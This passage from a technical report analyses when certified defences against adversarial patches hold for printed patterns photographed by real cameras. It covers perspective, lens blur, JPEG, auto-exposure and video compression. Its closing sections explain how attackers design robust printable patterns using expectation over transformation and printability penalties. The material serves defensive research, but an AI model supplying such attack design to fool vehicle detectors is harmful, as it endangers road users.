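The 1% certificate from the earlier example, for 144-pixel squares, covers the panel only when the camera is more than about 4.2 m away, and one for squares of 2% covers it down to about 2.9 m. According to the survey by Xiang and colleagues, most certified defences handle a single patch of around 2% of the image, and only a few have shown useful results above 10%, which this panel reaches at 1.3 m.

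Doubling the certified area adds little time. At 36 km/h, a vehicle travels from 4.2 m to 2.9 m away in about an eighth of a second, or fewer than four frames of video. But those last frames may not matter much for braking, since a car at that speed needs about 7 m to stop even when it brakes hard. The size of the print is a bigger concern, because the attacker chooses it and the distance at which a panel outgrows the 144-pixel square is proportional to the panel's width. A poster 2 m wide outgrows the square at almost 17 m.

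Photographs of real prints show a similar spread of sizes. In *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) gave 60 printed patches, each 10 inches across, to 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in public places and took 1,011 pictures. The patch usually fills about 2% of the picture, as it would for the example camera at 1.5 m, but it fills more than 10% in 64 of the pictures. Braunegg and colleagues measured size by the upright box around the patch, which overstates the area of their round patches by about a quarter. The box is still the right measure for a certificate that covers upright squares, because a disc needs the same square as a panel of equal width.

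### Turning and rolling

A square that covers the panel's footprint in the frontal view may not cover it in an oblique view, even though turning the panel reduces the footprint's area. If the panel is 5 m away and turns by 60 degrees about its vertical axis, one edge swings 22 cm towards the camera and the other 22 cm away. The width of the footprint shrinks from 120 to about 60 pixels, and the area falls by half. But the near edge is now 4.78 m away and measures $600/4.78\approx125$ pixels from top to bottom, while the far edge measures 115. A 120-pixel square fixed from the frontal view therefore misses a strip almost 3 pixels high at each end of the near edge. Even a 10-degree turn lengthens the near edge to 121 pixels.

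The excess is small because the panel is small compared with its distance. To a good approximation, the near edge grows by the fraction $s\sin\theta/(2Z)$, where $s$ is the panel's width. That is 4% at 5 m for the 60-degree turn, and about 12% at 2 m. A defender can absorb it with a slightly larger region, or with upright rectangles, which waste less space on a footprint half as wide as it is tall. (For ObjectSeeker, certified recall depended only moderately on the patch's aspect ratio.)

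Rolling the panel has a larger effect, because a square of side $s$ rolled by an angle $\varphi$ needs an upright square of side $s(\cos\varphi+\sin\varphi)$ to contain it. The footprint keeps its area, but at 45 degrees the upright square around it has twice that area. At 5 m, where the panel facing the camera spans 120 pixels, a roll of just over 13 degrees is enough to push it outside the 144-pixel square. To fit at every roll angle, the panel has to be at least 5.9 m away, compared with 4.2 m when it hangs straight.

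The outline also changes when the camera only rotates about its own centre. In that case $t$ is zero and the homography reduces to $KRK^{-1}$, which doesn't depend on the surface. The panel's image moves towards the edge of the frame and stretches, because a flat sensor spreads a given viewing angle over more pixels away from the centre. If the camera stays 5 m from the panel and turns 30 degrees to the side, the footprint becomes 160 pixels wide and up to 143 pixels high. It becomes too wide for the 144-pixel square at about 24 degrees. For a panel at an angle $\psi$ from the viewing direction, the area given by the formula above must be multiplied by $1/\cos^3\psi$, which is 1.54 at 30 degrees.

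Most photographs in the APRICOT collection show the patch at an angle, so a certificate that assumed a frontal view would not cover them. Three annotators judged the angle of each patch by eye, and the majority placed 39.1% of the pictures within 5 degrees of head-on, 59.5% between 5 and 45 degrees, and 1.5% beyond that. These groups are imprecise, since all three annotators agreed on only about 70% of the pictures. The collection also probably has fewer extreme angles than a camera on a passing vehicle would record, because its photographers set out to photograph the patches.

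### Full frames, crops and the network's input

The shares given so far are fractions of the full frame, which suits a detector that searches the whole scene. Many classifiers instead receive a crop around one object, and moving the camera closer then has almost no effect on the panel's share of the input. For example, if the panel hangs on the back of a lorry and the system cuts out a square that spans 2.5 m of the lorry, the crop is 300 pixels wide at 10 m and 600 at 5 m, but the panel takes up a fifth of its width at both distances. Once the crop is resized to 224 by 224 pixels, the panel spans about 45 pixels of the network's input and covers 4% of its area in both cases.

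Assuming that a patch covers a fixed percentage of the image can be sensible for traffic signs but poor for street scenes. Saxena and colleagues certified sign images against squares covering 2.4% of the image. If the crop around a 60 cm sign spans 70 cm, this corresponds to a sticker 11 cm wide at any distance. The limit on the attacker is then a physical size, which is easier to reason about than a share of a frame.

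The panel's share of the crop still depends on how tightly the system crops the image. If the crop around the lorry shrinks from 2.5 m to 2.25 m, the panel grows from 45 to 50 pixels. If a detector sets the crop, the pattern may influence the detector and shift the crop. Every pixel of the classifier's input can then change, which the patch certificate doesn't cover.

Resizing the full frame also changes the count, because the region set refers to the pixels that the defended model receives. Consider a detector with a 640 by 640 pixel input and a certificate for squares covering 1% of that input, which are 64 pixels wide. One common method shrinks the frame by a factor of three, to 640 by 360, and pads the rest. The panel then spans $200/Z$ pixels and fits into the 64-pixel square at distances of 3.1 m or more. Another method stretches the frame to fill the whole input. This shrinks the width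 by a factor of 3 but the height by only 1.7, so at 5 m the square panel becomes an upright rectangle of 40 by 71 pixels, which is too tall for the square. It fits only at 5.6 m or more. The minimum distance at which the panel fits into a 1% square is therefore 3.1 m, 4.2 m or 5.6 m, depending on whether the software pads the frame, leaves it as it is or stretches it. Resizing also blends neighbouring pixels, so the region needs some extra room at the edges.

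### Curved surfaces, cloth and real cameras

About a quarter of the APRICOT pictures show a print that isn't flat, although the patches were on stiff card. When a print bends, the quadrilateral joining its corners no longer contains the whole print in the image. If the panel followed the curve of a car door and bulged outwards by 5 cm along its vertical centre line, a camera 5 m away and 30 degrees below would show the middle of its top edge about 6 pixels above the straight line between the top two corners. A generous upright square mask would still cover the whole print, but a mask cut to the quadrilateral would leave part of it exposed.

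The corner argument still holds, because it does not require the corners to lie in one plane. If the print fits in a box, every point on the print is a weighted average of the box's eight corners, so its image lies inside the outline of the corners' projections. For the door, the box measures 0.5 by 0.5 by 0.05 m.

Cloth changes shape from frame to frame, so a box measured in one frame may not fit the next. If the cloth doesn't stretch, though, no two points on it can be farther apart than when it lies flat. A 0.5 m square therefore stays within 0.354 m of its centre, half its diagonal, however it folds. A ball of that radius at 5 m projects to a disc about 170 pixels wide, the same width as the flat panel rolled by 45 degrees, so a defender who has allowed for any roll has also allowed for folds. A knitted shirt does stretch, so the radius must increase to match. The certificate still covers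 a pattern with visible gaps, since the attack set includes patches that leave some pixels of the region unchanged.

Real lenses bend straight lines, especially towards the edge of the frame. The documentation for the vision library OpenCV describes the main effect as multiplying a point's offset from the image centre by $1+k_1r^2+k_2r^4+k_3r^6$, where $r$ is the distance from the centre in units of the focal length and the constants depend on the lens. For example, if a lens has a moderately strong $k_1=-0.2$ and the other constants are zero, a panel 2 m away near the side of the frame, with one edge 840 pixels from the centre, has the middle of that edge bowed outwards by about 2.6 pixels. At 5 m, the edge bows by less than half a pixel. The interior of the print still lands inside its outline, so one can account for the bending by tracing the bent edges instead of joining the corners with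 straight lines. Software can also straighten the image first, as Durand and colleagues assume, but then it has to compute new pixel values from neighbouring pixels.

A moving camera causes larger errors if it has a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of the sensor one after another. The survey *Deep Learning for Camera Calibration and Beyond* (2023) lists skew, smear and wobble among the resulting distortions and notes that such images depart from the pinhole model. Suppose the sensor takes 30 milliseconds to expose all 1,080 rows, and the panel passes sideways at 10 m/s, 5 m away. The panel moves across the image at 2,400 pixels per second, and its 120 rows take 3.3 milliseconds to expose. The last row is therefore 8 pixels out of line with the first, and the square becomes a parallelogram 128 pixels wide. If the camera also rotates, straight edges can look curved.

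A single homography cannot describe a pattern's outline in a rolling-shutter image taken by a moving camera, because each row has its own camera pose. *Image Stitching and Rectification for Hand-Held Cameras* (2020) instead uses a field of homographies that varies across the image. The outline is easier to bound. Each row of the image matches the same row of the picture that an ideal camera would have taken at that moment, so the pattern's footprint lies inside the union of its footprints for all the poses that the camera passes through during the exposure.

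### Choosing regions for a range of poses

The same union handles viewpoint changes in general. It consists of every pixel that the print can reach from any pose in the range, and the region set must contain it. Testing sample poses isn't enough for a proof, because the worst pose may lie between two samples.

Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026), in *Perception with Guarantees*, give an algorithm that closes this gap. They developed it for a different purpose, to locate a camera from a picture of a sign or runway marking whose shape they know. It starts from a box of poses, with an interval for each of the three position coordinates and the three angles, and proceeds as follows:

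1. It bounds the sines and cosines of the angles, and from these all the rotation matrices that can occur.
2. It computes, for each corner of the print, a set that contains the corner's position in the image for every pose in the box.
3. It draws the smallest outline without dents around all these sets and marks every pixel inside it.

They prove that the marked pixels include the whole target for every pose in the box, though the marked area may be larger than necessary. In their experiments, the error from approximating the curved paths of the corners averaged 18.6% of the main part of each corner's set, so some of the marked area was unnecessary. On a laptop, the preparation took about 0.4 to 1.1 seconds per box of poses for 200-by-200-pixel images, depending on the target.

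Some evidence suggests that the geometry holds outside simulation. Ladner and colleagues tested the method on 138 pictures of a slow-vehicle sign, taken from 0.5 to 1.5 m away with an event camera, a sensor that responds to changes in brightness. The returned set of poses contained the true pose every time. They used a calibrated camera and black-and-white images, and allowed 1% of the pixels to be wrong. The test supports the calculation of outlines, but not any claim about colours or pixels outside the sign. Santa Cruz and colleagues limit their guarantees to a bounded set of poses in which the target remains fully visible. A patch certificate can drop the visibility condition, because any part of a print outside the frame has no effect on the image.

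The required region size depends on whether the defender certifies views one at a time or all together. For single photographs, if the region set has squares at every position, each square only has to be large enough for the largest footprint, wherever the panel appears in the frame. A proof that treats a whole pose range as one input needs a single region containing the union of all the footprints, and sideways movement makes that union large. With the panel 5 m away, turning the camera by up to 1 degree to either side produces a union 162 pixels wide. Turning it by up to 10 degrees to either side produces a union 548 pixels wide, although no single footprint is wider than 124 pixels. Splitting the range into narrow slices keeps each union small but requires more proofs. Narrow slices also help because the share of images that Durand and colleagues could certify against camera movement alone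 fell as the range of angles grew.

For single photographs, the required squares are moderate in size. The following table lists them for the 0.5 m panel at distances of 5 m or more, with allowance for partly covered pixels.

| Poses covered | Side of square (pixels) | Share of the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera, upright, image centre | 121 | 0.71% |
| Turned up to 60° about its vertical axis | 127 | 0.78% |
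| Turned up to 60° and rolled up to 10° | 141 | 0.96% |
| Any orientation or folding, image centre | 172 | 1.43% |
| Any orientation or folding, up to 30° from the image centre | 229 | 2.53% |

The 144-pixel square from the example is thus large enough for a panel that hangs roughly straight near the middle of the picture. Allowing for a panel at any orientation over most of the frame requires two and a half times the area, which is somewhat more than the 2% for which most defences report results. These figures account only for geometry, and blur would increase them.

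A defence that hides the patch needs larger masks when the patch can cover a larger region. If the 32-pixel patch in the standard PatchCleanser setting can be rotated to any angle in the image plane, it can touch up to 47 pixel columns, and the masks have to be 76 pixels wide instead of 64. Each mask then hides 11.5% of the image instead of 8.2%, which somewhat lowers certified accuracy.

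## How optics, sensors and image processing change pixels outside the outline

A print can lie inside a certified region and still change pixels outside it. The lens spreads light from each point of the print over several pixels, and the camera's software computes many pixel values from neighbouring pixels or from the whole frame. A patch certificate applies only if no pixel outside the region changes.

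After the sensor records the light, processing follows a fairly standard order. *Adversarial RAW* (2022) lists white balance and gain, denoising, colour and tone correction (including sharpening), and finally colour conversion and compression. Colour interpolation usually comes before denoising. The image is then prepared for the detector, which *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes as resizing, normalising and padding. Normalising with fixed constants does not spread the pattern's effect to other pixels, because each pixel's new value depends only on its old one. If the software subtracts the mean of the current image instead, the pattern changes every pixel by shifting that mean.

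Comparing two photographs is not enough to identify the pixels a pattern has changed, because pixels also vary between photographs of an unchanged scene. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, photographed an unchanged laboratory scene every 30 seconds with three cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels differed between one picture and the next, and the largest difference averaged 75 grey levels out of 255. The reference image therefore has to be the picture that the same sensor would have recorded at the same moment, noise included, with the panel blank.

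### Blur, interpolation and compression

The point spread function $h$ describes how the optics distribute the light of a single scene point over the pixels. If the pattern changes the light meant for pixel $q$ by $\Delta(q)$, the change recorded at pixel $p$ is

$$\Delta'(p)=\sum_{q\,\in\,\text{footprint}}h(p-q)\,\Delta(q).$$

If $h$ is zero everywhere more than $\rho$ pixels from its centre, the blur cannot spread changes more than $\rho$ pixels beyond the footprint. The distance $\rho$ is the reach of the blur.

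*veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026) uses such a function for an airborne infrared camera used to look for wildfires. The sensor's manufacturer supplied the function and checked it in the laboratory. Light from a point spreads over 5 by 5 pixels, a reach of 2 pixels from the center, with "negligible energy outside this area". The amount of blur varies even between units of the same model, so a defender needs the largest reach of any unit.

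Blur can change pixel values outside the outline even where it seems negligible. Suppose the point spread function is a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel, and a large white panel turns black. The light changes by about 6 grey levels two pixels beyond the panel's edge, and by about 0.3 three pixels beyond. Cameras then brighten dark tones for display. The standard sRGB encoding multiplies changes near black by almost 13, so the 0.3 becomes about 4.4. The change falls below half a level only at 3.6 pixels. Beyond that distance, even a hundredth of a level can change how a value is rounded, so the defender can guarantee only that a pixel changes by at most one grey level, not that it stays the same.

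Defocus has a sharper limit. A point at distance $Z$, seen through a lens focused at distance $Z_0$, becomes a disc with a diameter of about

$$f\,D\,\left|\frac{1}{Z}-\frac{1}{Z_0}\right|$$

pixels, where $D$ is the width of the lens opening and $f$ the focal length in pixels. For the example camera with a 3 mm opening and the focus at infinity, the disc is 0.7 pixels wide for a panel 5 m away and 1.8 pixels for one at 2 m. The reach is half of that. If the lens is wrongly focused at 0.5 m, the disc at 5 m is 6.5 pixels wide.

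Motion blur covers every pixel that the footprint crosses while the shutter is open. The panel in the rolling-shutter example crosses the image at 2,400 pixels per second, so a 1-millisecond exposure widens the changed area by 2.4 pixels and a 5-millisecond exposure widens it by 12. Exposures lengthen as the light fades, so a limit on the changed area measured at noon may be too small at dusk.

Most colour sensors record only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera interpolates the other two colours from nearby pixels. Simple methods use a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, which gives a reach of 1 pixel, and better ones often use 5 by 5, which gives a reach of 2. Sharpening subtracts a blurred copy of the image, so it reaches as far as the blur does, which is 2 pixels for a 5 by 5 filter. Denoising can reach much farther. For example, a non-local filter averages pixels with similar surroundings.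 If it searches 10 pixels in each direction and compares surroundings that extend 3 pixels, its reach is 13.

Resizing computes each new pixel as a weighted average over a window of old ones. When software shrinks an image and widens the window to match, the window extends $k$ pixels of the new image to each side, where $k$ is 1 for linear interpolation, 2 for cubic and 3 for the common Lanczos filter. If the changed area is $W$ pixels wide and the image shrinks by a factor $c$, at most $\lceil (W-1)/c+2k\rceil$ columns of the new image change.

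JPEG compression works on blocks. As *PAD* (2024) summarises it, the encoder converts the colours and then turns each block of pixels into a set of frequencies. It stores these as rounded numbers, so a change to one pixel can alter the whole block. The blocks measure 8 by 8 pixels for brightness. For colour, many encoders first halve the resolution in both directions, and a colour block then covers 16 by 16 pixels of the picture. On decoding, smooth enlargement of the colours carries a change one pixel past the block's edge. A changed area $W$ pixels wide touches at most

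$$\left\lceil\frac{W-1}{16}\right\rceil+1$$

colour blocks along each axis. The reach depends on where the area lies relative to the block grid, and can be up to 16 pixels on one side.

### The region for a 32-pixel patch

The reaches of successive steps add up because each step spreads the changes made by the one before. For example, a network with a 224 by 224 pixel input might receive a 448 by 448 crop of the camera's frame, reduced to half its width and height. A patch 32 pixels wide in the network's input is then 64 pixels wide in the frame. Suppose the lens has a reach of 2 pixels, the image moves 2 pixels during the exposure, interpolation and sharpening each have a reach of 2 pixels, and there is no denoising. Before compression, the changed area is then $64+4+2+4+4=78$ pixels wide.

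The effect of the remaining steps depends on their order. The camera may compress the full frame, which software later decodes, crops and shrinks, or it may crop and shrink the frame first and then compress the small image. The table gives the greatest width of the changed area when the resizing uses linear interpolation.

| Stage | Compress, then resize | Resize, then compress |
|---|---|---|
| Footprint in the frame | 64 | 64 |
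| After lens, motion, interpolation and sharpening | 78 | 78 |
| After the first of the two steps | 98 | 41 |
| At the network's input | 51 | 66 |

The patch covers 2% of the input, but a sound certificate must cover a region of 51 by 51 pixels (5.2%) if the image is compressed before it is shrunk, and 66 by 66 pixels (8.7%) if it is compressed afterward. The second region is larger because a 16-pixel block takes up a larger share of a smaller image. Without compression, a region of 41 by 41 pixels would be enough.

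Going from 32-pixel to 64-pixel patches lowered PatchCleanser's certified accuracy by 16 percentage points. If a detector receives the full frame, the pattern must instead be farther away to fit within the same patch size. With the same blur and compression, the 0.5 m panel from the earlier example fits into a 144-pixel square only from 6.1 m away, compared with 4.2 m when only geometry is considered.

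Knowing the block grid allows slightly narrower masks. When compression is the last step, the changed area is a run of whole blocks plus a one-pixel border, so it can start at only 11 positions along each axis. Six masks per axis, each 82 pixels wide, cover all of these positions. PatchCleanser's general formula, which allows for a 66-pixel patch at any position, gives masks 92 pixels wide.

### Exposure, colour and stray light

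The effects described so far fade or stop near the panel. Others change the whole frame, so only a mask covering the entire image would contain them. No published study appears to have measured how much a printed pattern changes the exposure or compression of the rest of a picture, so the figures below are derived from how cameras form images rather than from experiments.

Automatic exposure is the clearest case. *Examining Autoexposure for Challenging Scenes* (Tedla, Yang and Brown, 2023) describes the usual method. The camera averages the sensor's raw values and adjusts the shutter time to bring that average to a target called the key, typically 0.18 to 0.23 of full scale. Raw values are proportional to exposure, so the adjustment multiplies every pixel by the same factor.

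Let the panel fill a share $a$ of the frame. Write $s$ for the average brightness of everything else, $p_0$ for that of the blank panel and $p_1$ for that of the pattern. Compared with the reference image, the pattern multiplies all the other pixels by

$$g=\frac{(1-a)\,s+a\,p_0}{(1-a)\,s+a\,p_1}.$$

Suppose the surroundings reflect 18% of the light on average, the blank panel 90% and an almost black pattern 4%. For a panel that fills 1% of the frame, $g$ is 1.048. A mid-grey pixel rises from level 118 to about 120, and bright pixels rise by up to 5 levels. At 2 m, where the panel fills 4.3% of the frame, $g$ is 1.21. The mid-grey pixel rises to 129, and bright pixels rise by up to 21 levels. Most patterns are neither white nor black and cause smaller shifts, but a certificate for arbitrary content has to allow for the extremes.

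The share $a$ can differ from the panel's share of the area. Many cameras give faces more weight, and one method tested by Tedla and colleagues favours whatever stands out, as a bold pattern is likely to. The machine-vision camera in *Active Control of Camera Parameters for Object Detection Algorithms* (2017) averages only over a chosen part of the frame. A panel outside that part has no effect on the exposure, while $a$ is 1 if the panel fills it. Tedla and colleagues also smooth the exposure over several time steps, so a pattern can still affect the brightness after it has left the picture.

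Newer designs may localise a patch's effect on exposure. *Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) notes that conventional cameras use one exposure for the whole image, and proposes a method that gives each block of 16 by 16 pixels a separate exposure time. This would limit the spread only if the network chose each block's exposure from nearby pixels alone.

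Automatic white balance has a similar effect on colour. One simple rule assumes that the average colour of a scene is grey and scales the three colour channels until their means agree. If a white panel filling 1% of the frame turns a saturated red, the green and blue means fall by 4.6%, and the camera raises green and blue everywhere by 4.8% relative to red. *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?* (Afifi and Brown, 2019) tested six ImageNet classifiers on pictures with simulated white-balance errors, and accuracy dropped by 10 to 11 percentage points. The errors imitated camera settings from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin, roughly from lamplight to a cloudy sky. A small panel would cause a much weaker colour cast, so the result shows that classifiers are sensitive to colour balance but doesn't estimate a pattern's effect.

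Tone mapping follows white balance and compresses the brightness range. If the camera derives the tone curve from the whole image's brightness distribution, the pattern can change the curve applied to every pixel. Some cameras also use a different curve in each neighbourhood, and this local tone mapping often spreads the pattern's effect much farther than the filters above do.

Glare comes from light that scatters or reflects inside the lens. It forms the wide, faint tail of the point spread function, which *Stray-light contamination and spatial deconvolution of slit-spectrograph observations* (2011), a study of solar telescopes, models separately from the narrow core. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) notes that stray light lowers the contrast of the whole scene and can come from objects slightly outside the field of view. A panel just outside the frame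 can therefore still affect the image.

Laboratories can measure veiling glare directly by photographing a black target in bright surroundings and comparing the black and white levels, each relative to the level with the lens capped, as *A True Assessment of Flat Lenses for Broadband Imaging Applications* (2021) describes. If a lens scatters 1% of the incoming light evenly across the frame, turning the panel that covers 1% of the frame from white to black changes other pixels by 0.02 grey levels, or by about 0.3 in near-black pixels after display encoding. This change is tiny for a matt print, but a glossy print that reflects the sun into the lens could contribute far more, so its bound has to be based on the gloss of the surface.

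The print also changes the light in the scene. A print that replaces the surface of an existing panel casts no new shadow, but an added board does, and its shadow may fall far from the board in the image. In both cases, the print can also change how much light reflects onto nearby surfaces. Suppose a matt white panel stands upright on the ground and receives as much light as the ground does. If a print turns the panel almost black, the ground half a metre in front of it loses about 6% of its light, or some 3 grey levels in a mid-grey pixel. The loss is 1.3% at one metre and 0.2% at two metres. The affected area of ground has a fixed size, so it covers more pixels as the camera approaches.

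With video compression, there is no fixed limit on how many pixels beyond the outline the pattern's effect can spread. The encoder predicts each block from earlier frames or from neighbouring blocks and stores a rounded correction. A block beside the panel may be predicted from a place where the pattern was one frame earlier, and the rounding error then depends on the pattern. Later frames can copy that error. Key frames, which don't depend on earlier frames, stop the copying over time, but in many formats a change can still pass from block to block within a key frame. If the encoder has to meet a fixed data rate, a finely detailed pattern also uses up bits, so the encoder rounds the rest of the picture more coarsely.

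### Enlarging the region and fixing the camera settings

A defender can account for blur, interpolation, resizing and JPEG blocks by certifying a larger region, which certified defences allow. *PatchCensor* (2021), for instance, assumes a conservative upper bound on the region's size but does not specify where the bound comes from. The calculation above can supply this bound if the defender knows every filter in the camera. Manufacturers often keep their processing secret, in which case the defender can only estimate from test pictures how far each filter spreads a change, and the resulting bound is unproven.

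Masking the decoded frame at full resolution, before shrinking it, also helps because the mask removes the pattern before resizing can spread it.

Preventing whole-frame effects requires changes to the camera. With a fixed exposure time, gain and white balance, $g$ is exactly 1. *Breaking the Illusion* (Schack, Petrovic and Saukh, 2024) fixed the exposure in its tests of printed patches, partly to produce overexposed pictures, so its results do not include any effect that a patch has through automatic exposure. A fixed exposure has a drawback on the road, because when a vehicle leaves a tunnel its pictures may be too overexposed to show much. A separate light meter with the panel outside its field of view would let the exposure adjust to daylight without responding to the pattern. Storing each frame separately, at a fixed quality, avoids the problems of video prediction but produces more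 data.

After these measures, glare, reflected light and the tails of the blur still change distant pixels by a fraction of a grey level, and the strict definition of the attack set excludes even changes that small.

### Free pixels inside, small changes outside

A mixed threat model tolerates them. It leaves the pixels inside the region free and lets every other pixel move by at most $\varepsilon$:

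$$\mathcal{A}_{R,\varepsilon}(x)=\{\,x'\in[0,1]^{W\times H\times 3}:\ \text{for some }r\in R,\ |x'_i-x_i|\le\varepsilon\text{ at every pixel }i\text{ outside }r\,\}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0$ this is the ordinary attack set. For larger $\varepsilon$ it is a union of ordinary ones. Given any $x'$ in the mixed set, build a new image $\tilde x$ that equals $x'$ outside the region and $x$ inside it. Then $\tilde x$ differs from $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, and $x'$ is an ordinary patch attack on $\tilde x$. Hence

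$$\mathcal{A}_{R,\varepsilon}(x)=\bigcup_{|\tilde x-x|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{A}_R(\tilde x).$$

A mixed certificate for $x$ is therefore an ordinary patch certificate that holds for every reference image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) restates PatchCleanser's condition that the label must be correct under every pair of masks. In the mixed version, each of the 666 doubly masked images must keep the correct label under all changes of up to $\varepsilon$ to the visible pixels. A defender therefore has to prove this for each image instead of running the network on it once.

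Voting defences allow some of these proofs to fail. Let $u$ be the number of bands whose vote the defender cannot prove stable under changes of $\varepsilon$. Each of them might switch sides like a band that touches the patch, so with bands of $s$ columns and a patch $m$ columns wide, the correct label needs a lead of

$$2(m+s-1+u).$$

In the earlier example, the image had a lead of 110 votes, and certifying it against a 32-pixel patch requires 100. In the mixed model, the same image can still be certified with up to five unproven bands.

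The interval method of Chiang and colleagues needs the least adjustment, because the defender only has to let the pixels outside the patch vary by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. But its accuracy was low even without this change. *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that it was below 50% on unattacked images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel pictures.

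More recent verifiers also accept a separate range for each pixel. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses such ranges to model a sunbeam across a stop sign, with the photograph as the lower limit and a white triangle as the upper one. The mixed set could be described the same way, with one set of ranges per patch position. But the target in the sunbeam example was to certify 90% of the possible images by volume, and an attacker could use one from the remaining 10%.

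No published certificate appears to cover both an arbitrary patch and bounded changes elsewhere in the image. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) covers several kinds of small change, but only one at a time. In the closest result, *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026), Delattre, Wu and colleagues certify a safety filter against an attacker who replaces words in a text and also slightly alters the accompanying image. They prove that separate certificates for the text and the image do not in general imply a joint one. Likewise, a patch certificate for $x$ and a proof that small changes to $x$ are harmless do not cover an image that has both a patch and small changes.

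Network size is the main obstacle. In November 2026 the annual verification competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), included two vision transformers for CIFAR-10 with at most 76,000 parameters each, while ordinary vision transformers have tens of millions. The task was to prove, within 100 seconds per image, that their answers stay the same when pixels change by one grey level. At that limit, 666 proofs could take 18.5 hours. The competition also included VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but with only 18 test cases, some of which altered a single pixel. For detectors, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a cut-down YOLOv2 that takes 52-by-52-pixel images.

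Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image, can handle large networks but measures a change by its total Euclidean length. If pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, shifting every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by three grey levels gives a length of 4.6. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 would leave few images recognisable. Even if 99.9% of the noisy copies got the right label, the standard formula that Delattre and colleagues quote would certify changes only up to a length of 3.1.

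Exposure multiplies every pixel by the same number $g$, so a proof that lets each pixel change independently covers many changes that exposure cannot cause. A defender could instead prove that the answer holds for every $g$ in an interval, plus a very small $\varepsilon$ for glare and rounding. Such proofs exist for whole-frame changes, on small networks and without a patch. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) described smooth brightness changes across CIFAR-10 images with 16 parameters. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) combined contrast changes of 10% with brightness changes of 1% and rotations of 2 degrees on handwritten digits.

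The wildfire project gives some idea of what is feasible on a network in actual use. When Refaeli and colleagues varied one number, the intensity of a fire, the verifier settled every query in under five minutes. The proofs became much harder when they varied four numbers describing the position, blur and intensity of a point of light. Exposure requires only one number, but white balance adds two more and local tone mapping adds many, so a defender who wants a mixed certificate has good reason to switch white balance and tone mapping to fixed settings first.

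## How printing and photographing weaken adversarial patterns

The certified region can be too small for a physical pattern because of perspective or because the pattern is spread out. Colour does not cause this problem, because a patch certificate covers any pixel values, and a printer and camera can reproduce only some of them. Physical tests measure how much of its effect a pattern loses when it is printed and photographed. That loss matters to attackers and to anyone estimating everyday risk, but it does not strengthen the certificate's proof.

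### Printable colours and visible detail

A screen mixes red, green and blue light. A printer lays cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink on paper, and each ink absorbs part of the light that falls on it. A printer's gamut, the range of colours it can produce, does not include the most saturated greens and blues of a screen, and its black still reflects some light.

Printing and photographing a pattern considerably narrows its brightness range. Suppose black ink reflects 4% of the light and white paper 90%, and the camera's exposure puts a perfectly white surface at level 255. After the standard sRGB encoding, the print's pixel values lie between about 56 and 243. If the print hangs in shade that receives a quarter of the light, and the exposure stays the same, they lie between about 25 and 130. Each pixel can then take at most 7% of all possible colour values, and limits on saturation reduce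 this further.

Attackers plan for this. While they optimise a pattern, they add a penalty for colours that the printer cannot reproduce, the non-printability score. One common form is

$$\sum_i\,\min_{c\in C}\,\lVert p_i-c\rVert,$$

where $p_i$ is the colour of the pattern's pixel $i$ and $C$ is a list of printable colours, which the attacker can get by printing a colour chart and photographing it. A second penalty, total variation, adds up how much each pixel differs from its neighbours to the right and below. It favours smooth patterns, because printers and cameras handle abrupt changes from pixel to pixel badly.

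The evidence that the printability score helps is thin. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, varied its weight from 0 to 0.5 and saw little change in the attack's success. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, tested an existing pattern and a version trained without the score against a person detector. The detector's average precision was 25.0% with the existing pattern and 44.6% with the version trained without the score, so dropping the score made the attack weaker. One would expect the opposite in a digital test, and chance differences between training runs may explain the result. Neither comparison used printed patterns, so they don't establish how much the score helps in print.

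As the camera moves away, the pattern loses detail as well as area in the image, because neighbouring cells fall into the same pixel and their colours mix. Bagley and colleagues therefore built patterns from clusters of uniform colour, and found in digital tests that the attack worked poorly with fewer than about 1,000 clusters. A square pattern with 1,000 clusters has about 32 along each side. On the 0.5 m panel from the earlier example, each cluster would be about 4 pixels wide at 5 m, 2 at 10 m and 1 at 20 m, where even slight blur would mix it with its neighbours.

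### Optimising over sampled transformations

An attacker who prints a pattern does not control the camera, so the pattern has to work in many views. The usual method generalises the averaging that Brown and colleagues used for their toaster sticker. Braunegg and colleagues write it as

$$\hat p=\arg\min_{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x,p)),\,y'\big)\big].$$

Here $t(x,p)$ is a photograph $x$ with the pattern $p$ pasted in after a random transformation $t$, $f$ is the detector, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the detector outputs the attacker's chosen class $y'$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over photographs and transformations, and the method is called expectation over transformation.

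How well a pattern works depends on which transformations the attacker samples when designing it. Yuan and Zhang tested this in 3D computer reconstructions of real scenes, where they could attach a pattern to an object and render it from any camera position. Patterns designed without sampled transformations almost never worked away from the original view. Sampling small transformations helped a little and sampling large ones helped a lot, but very large ones brought no consistent further gain. Geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective accounted for most of the benefit. Sampling only blur, noise and compression left the success rate close to zero in most views.

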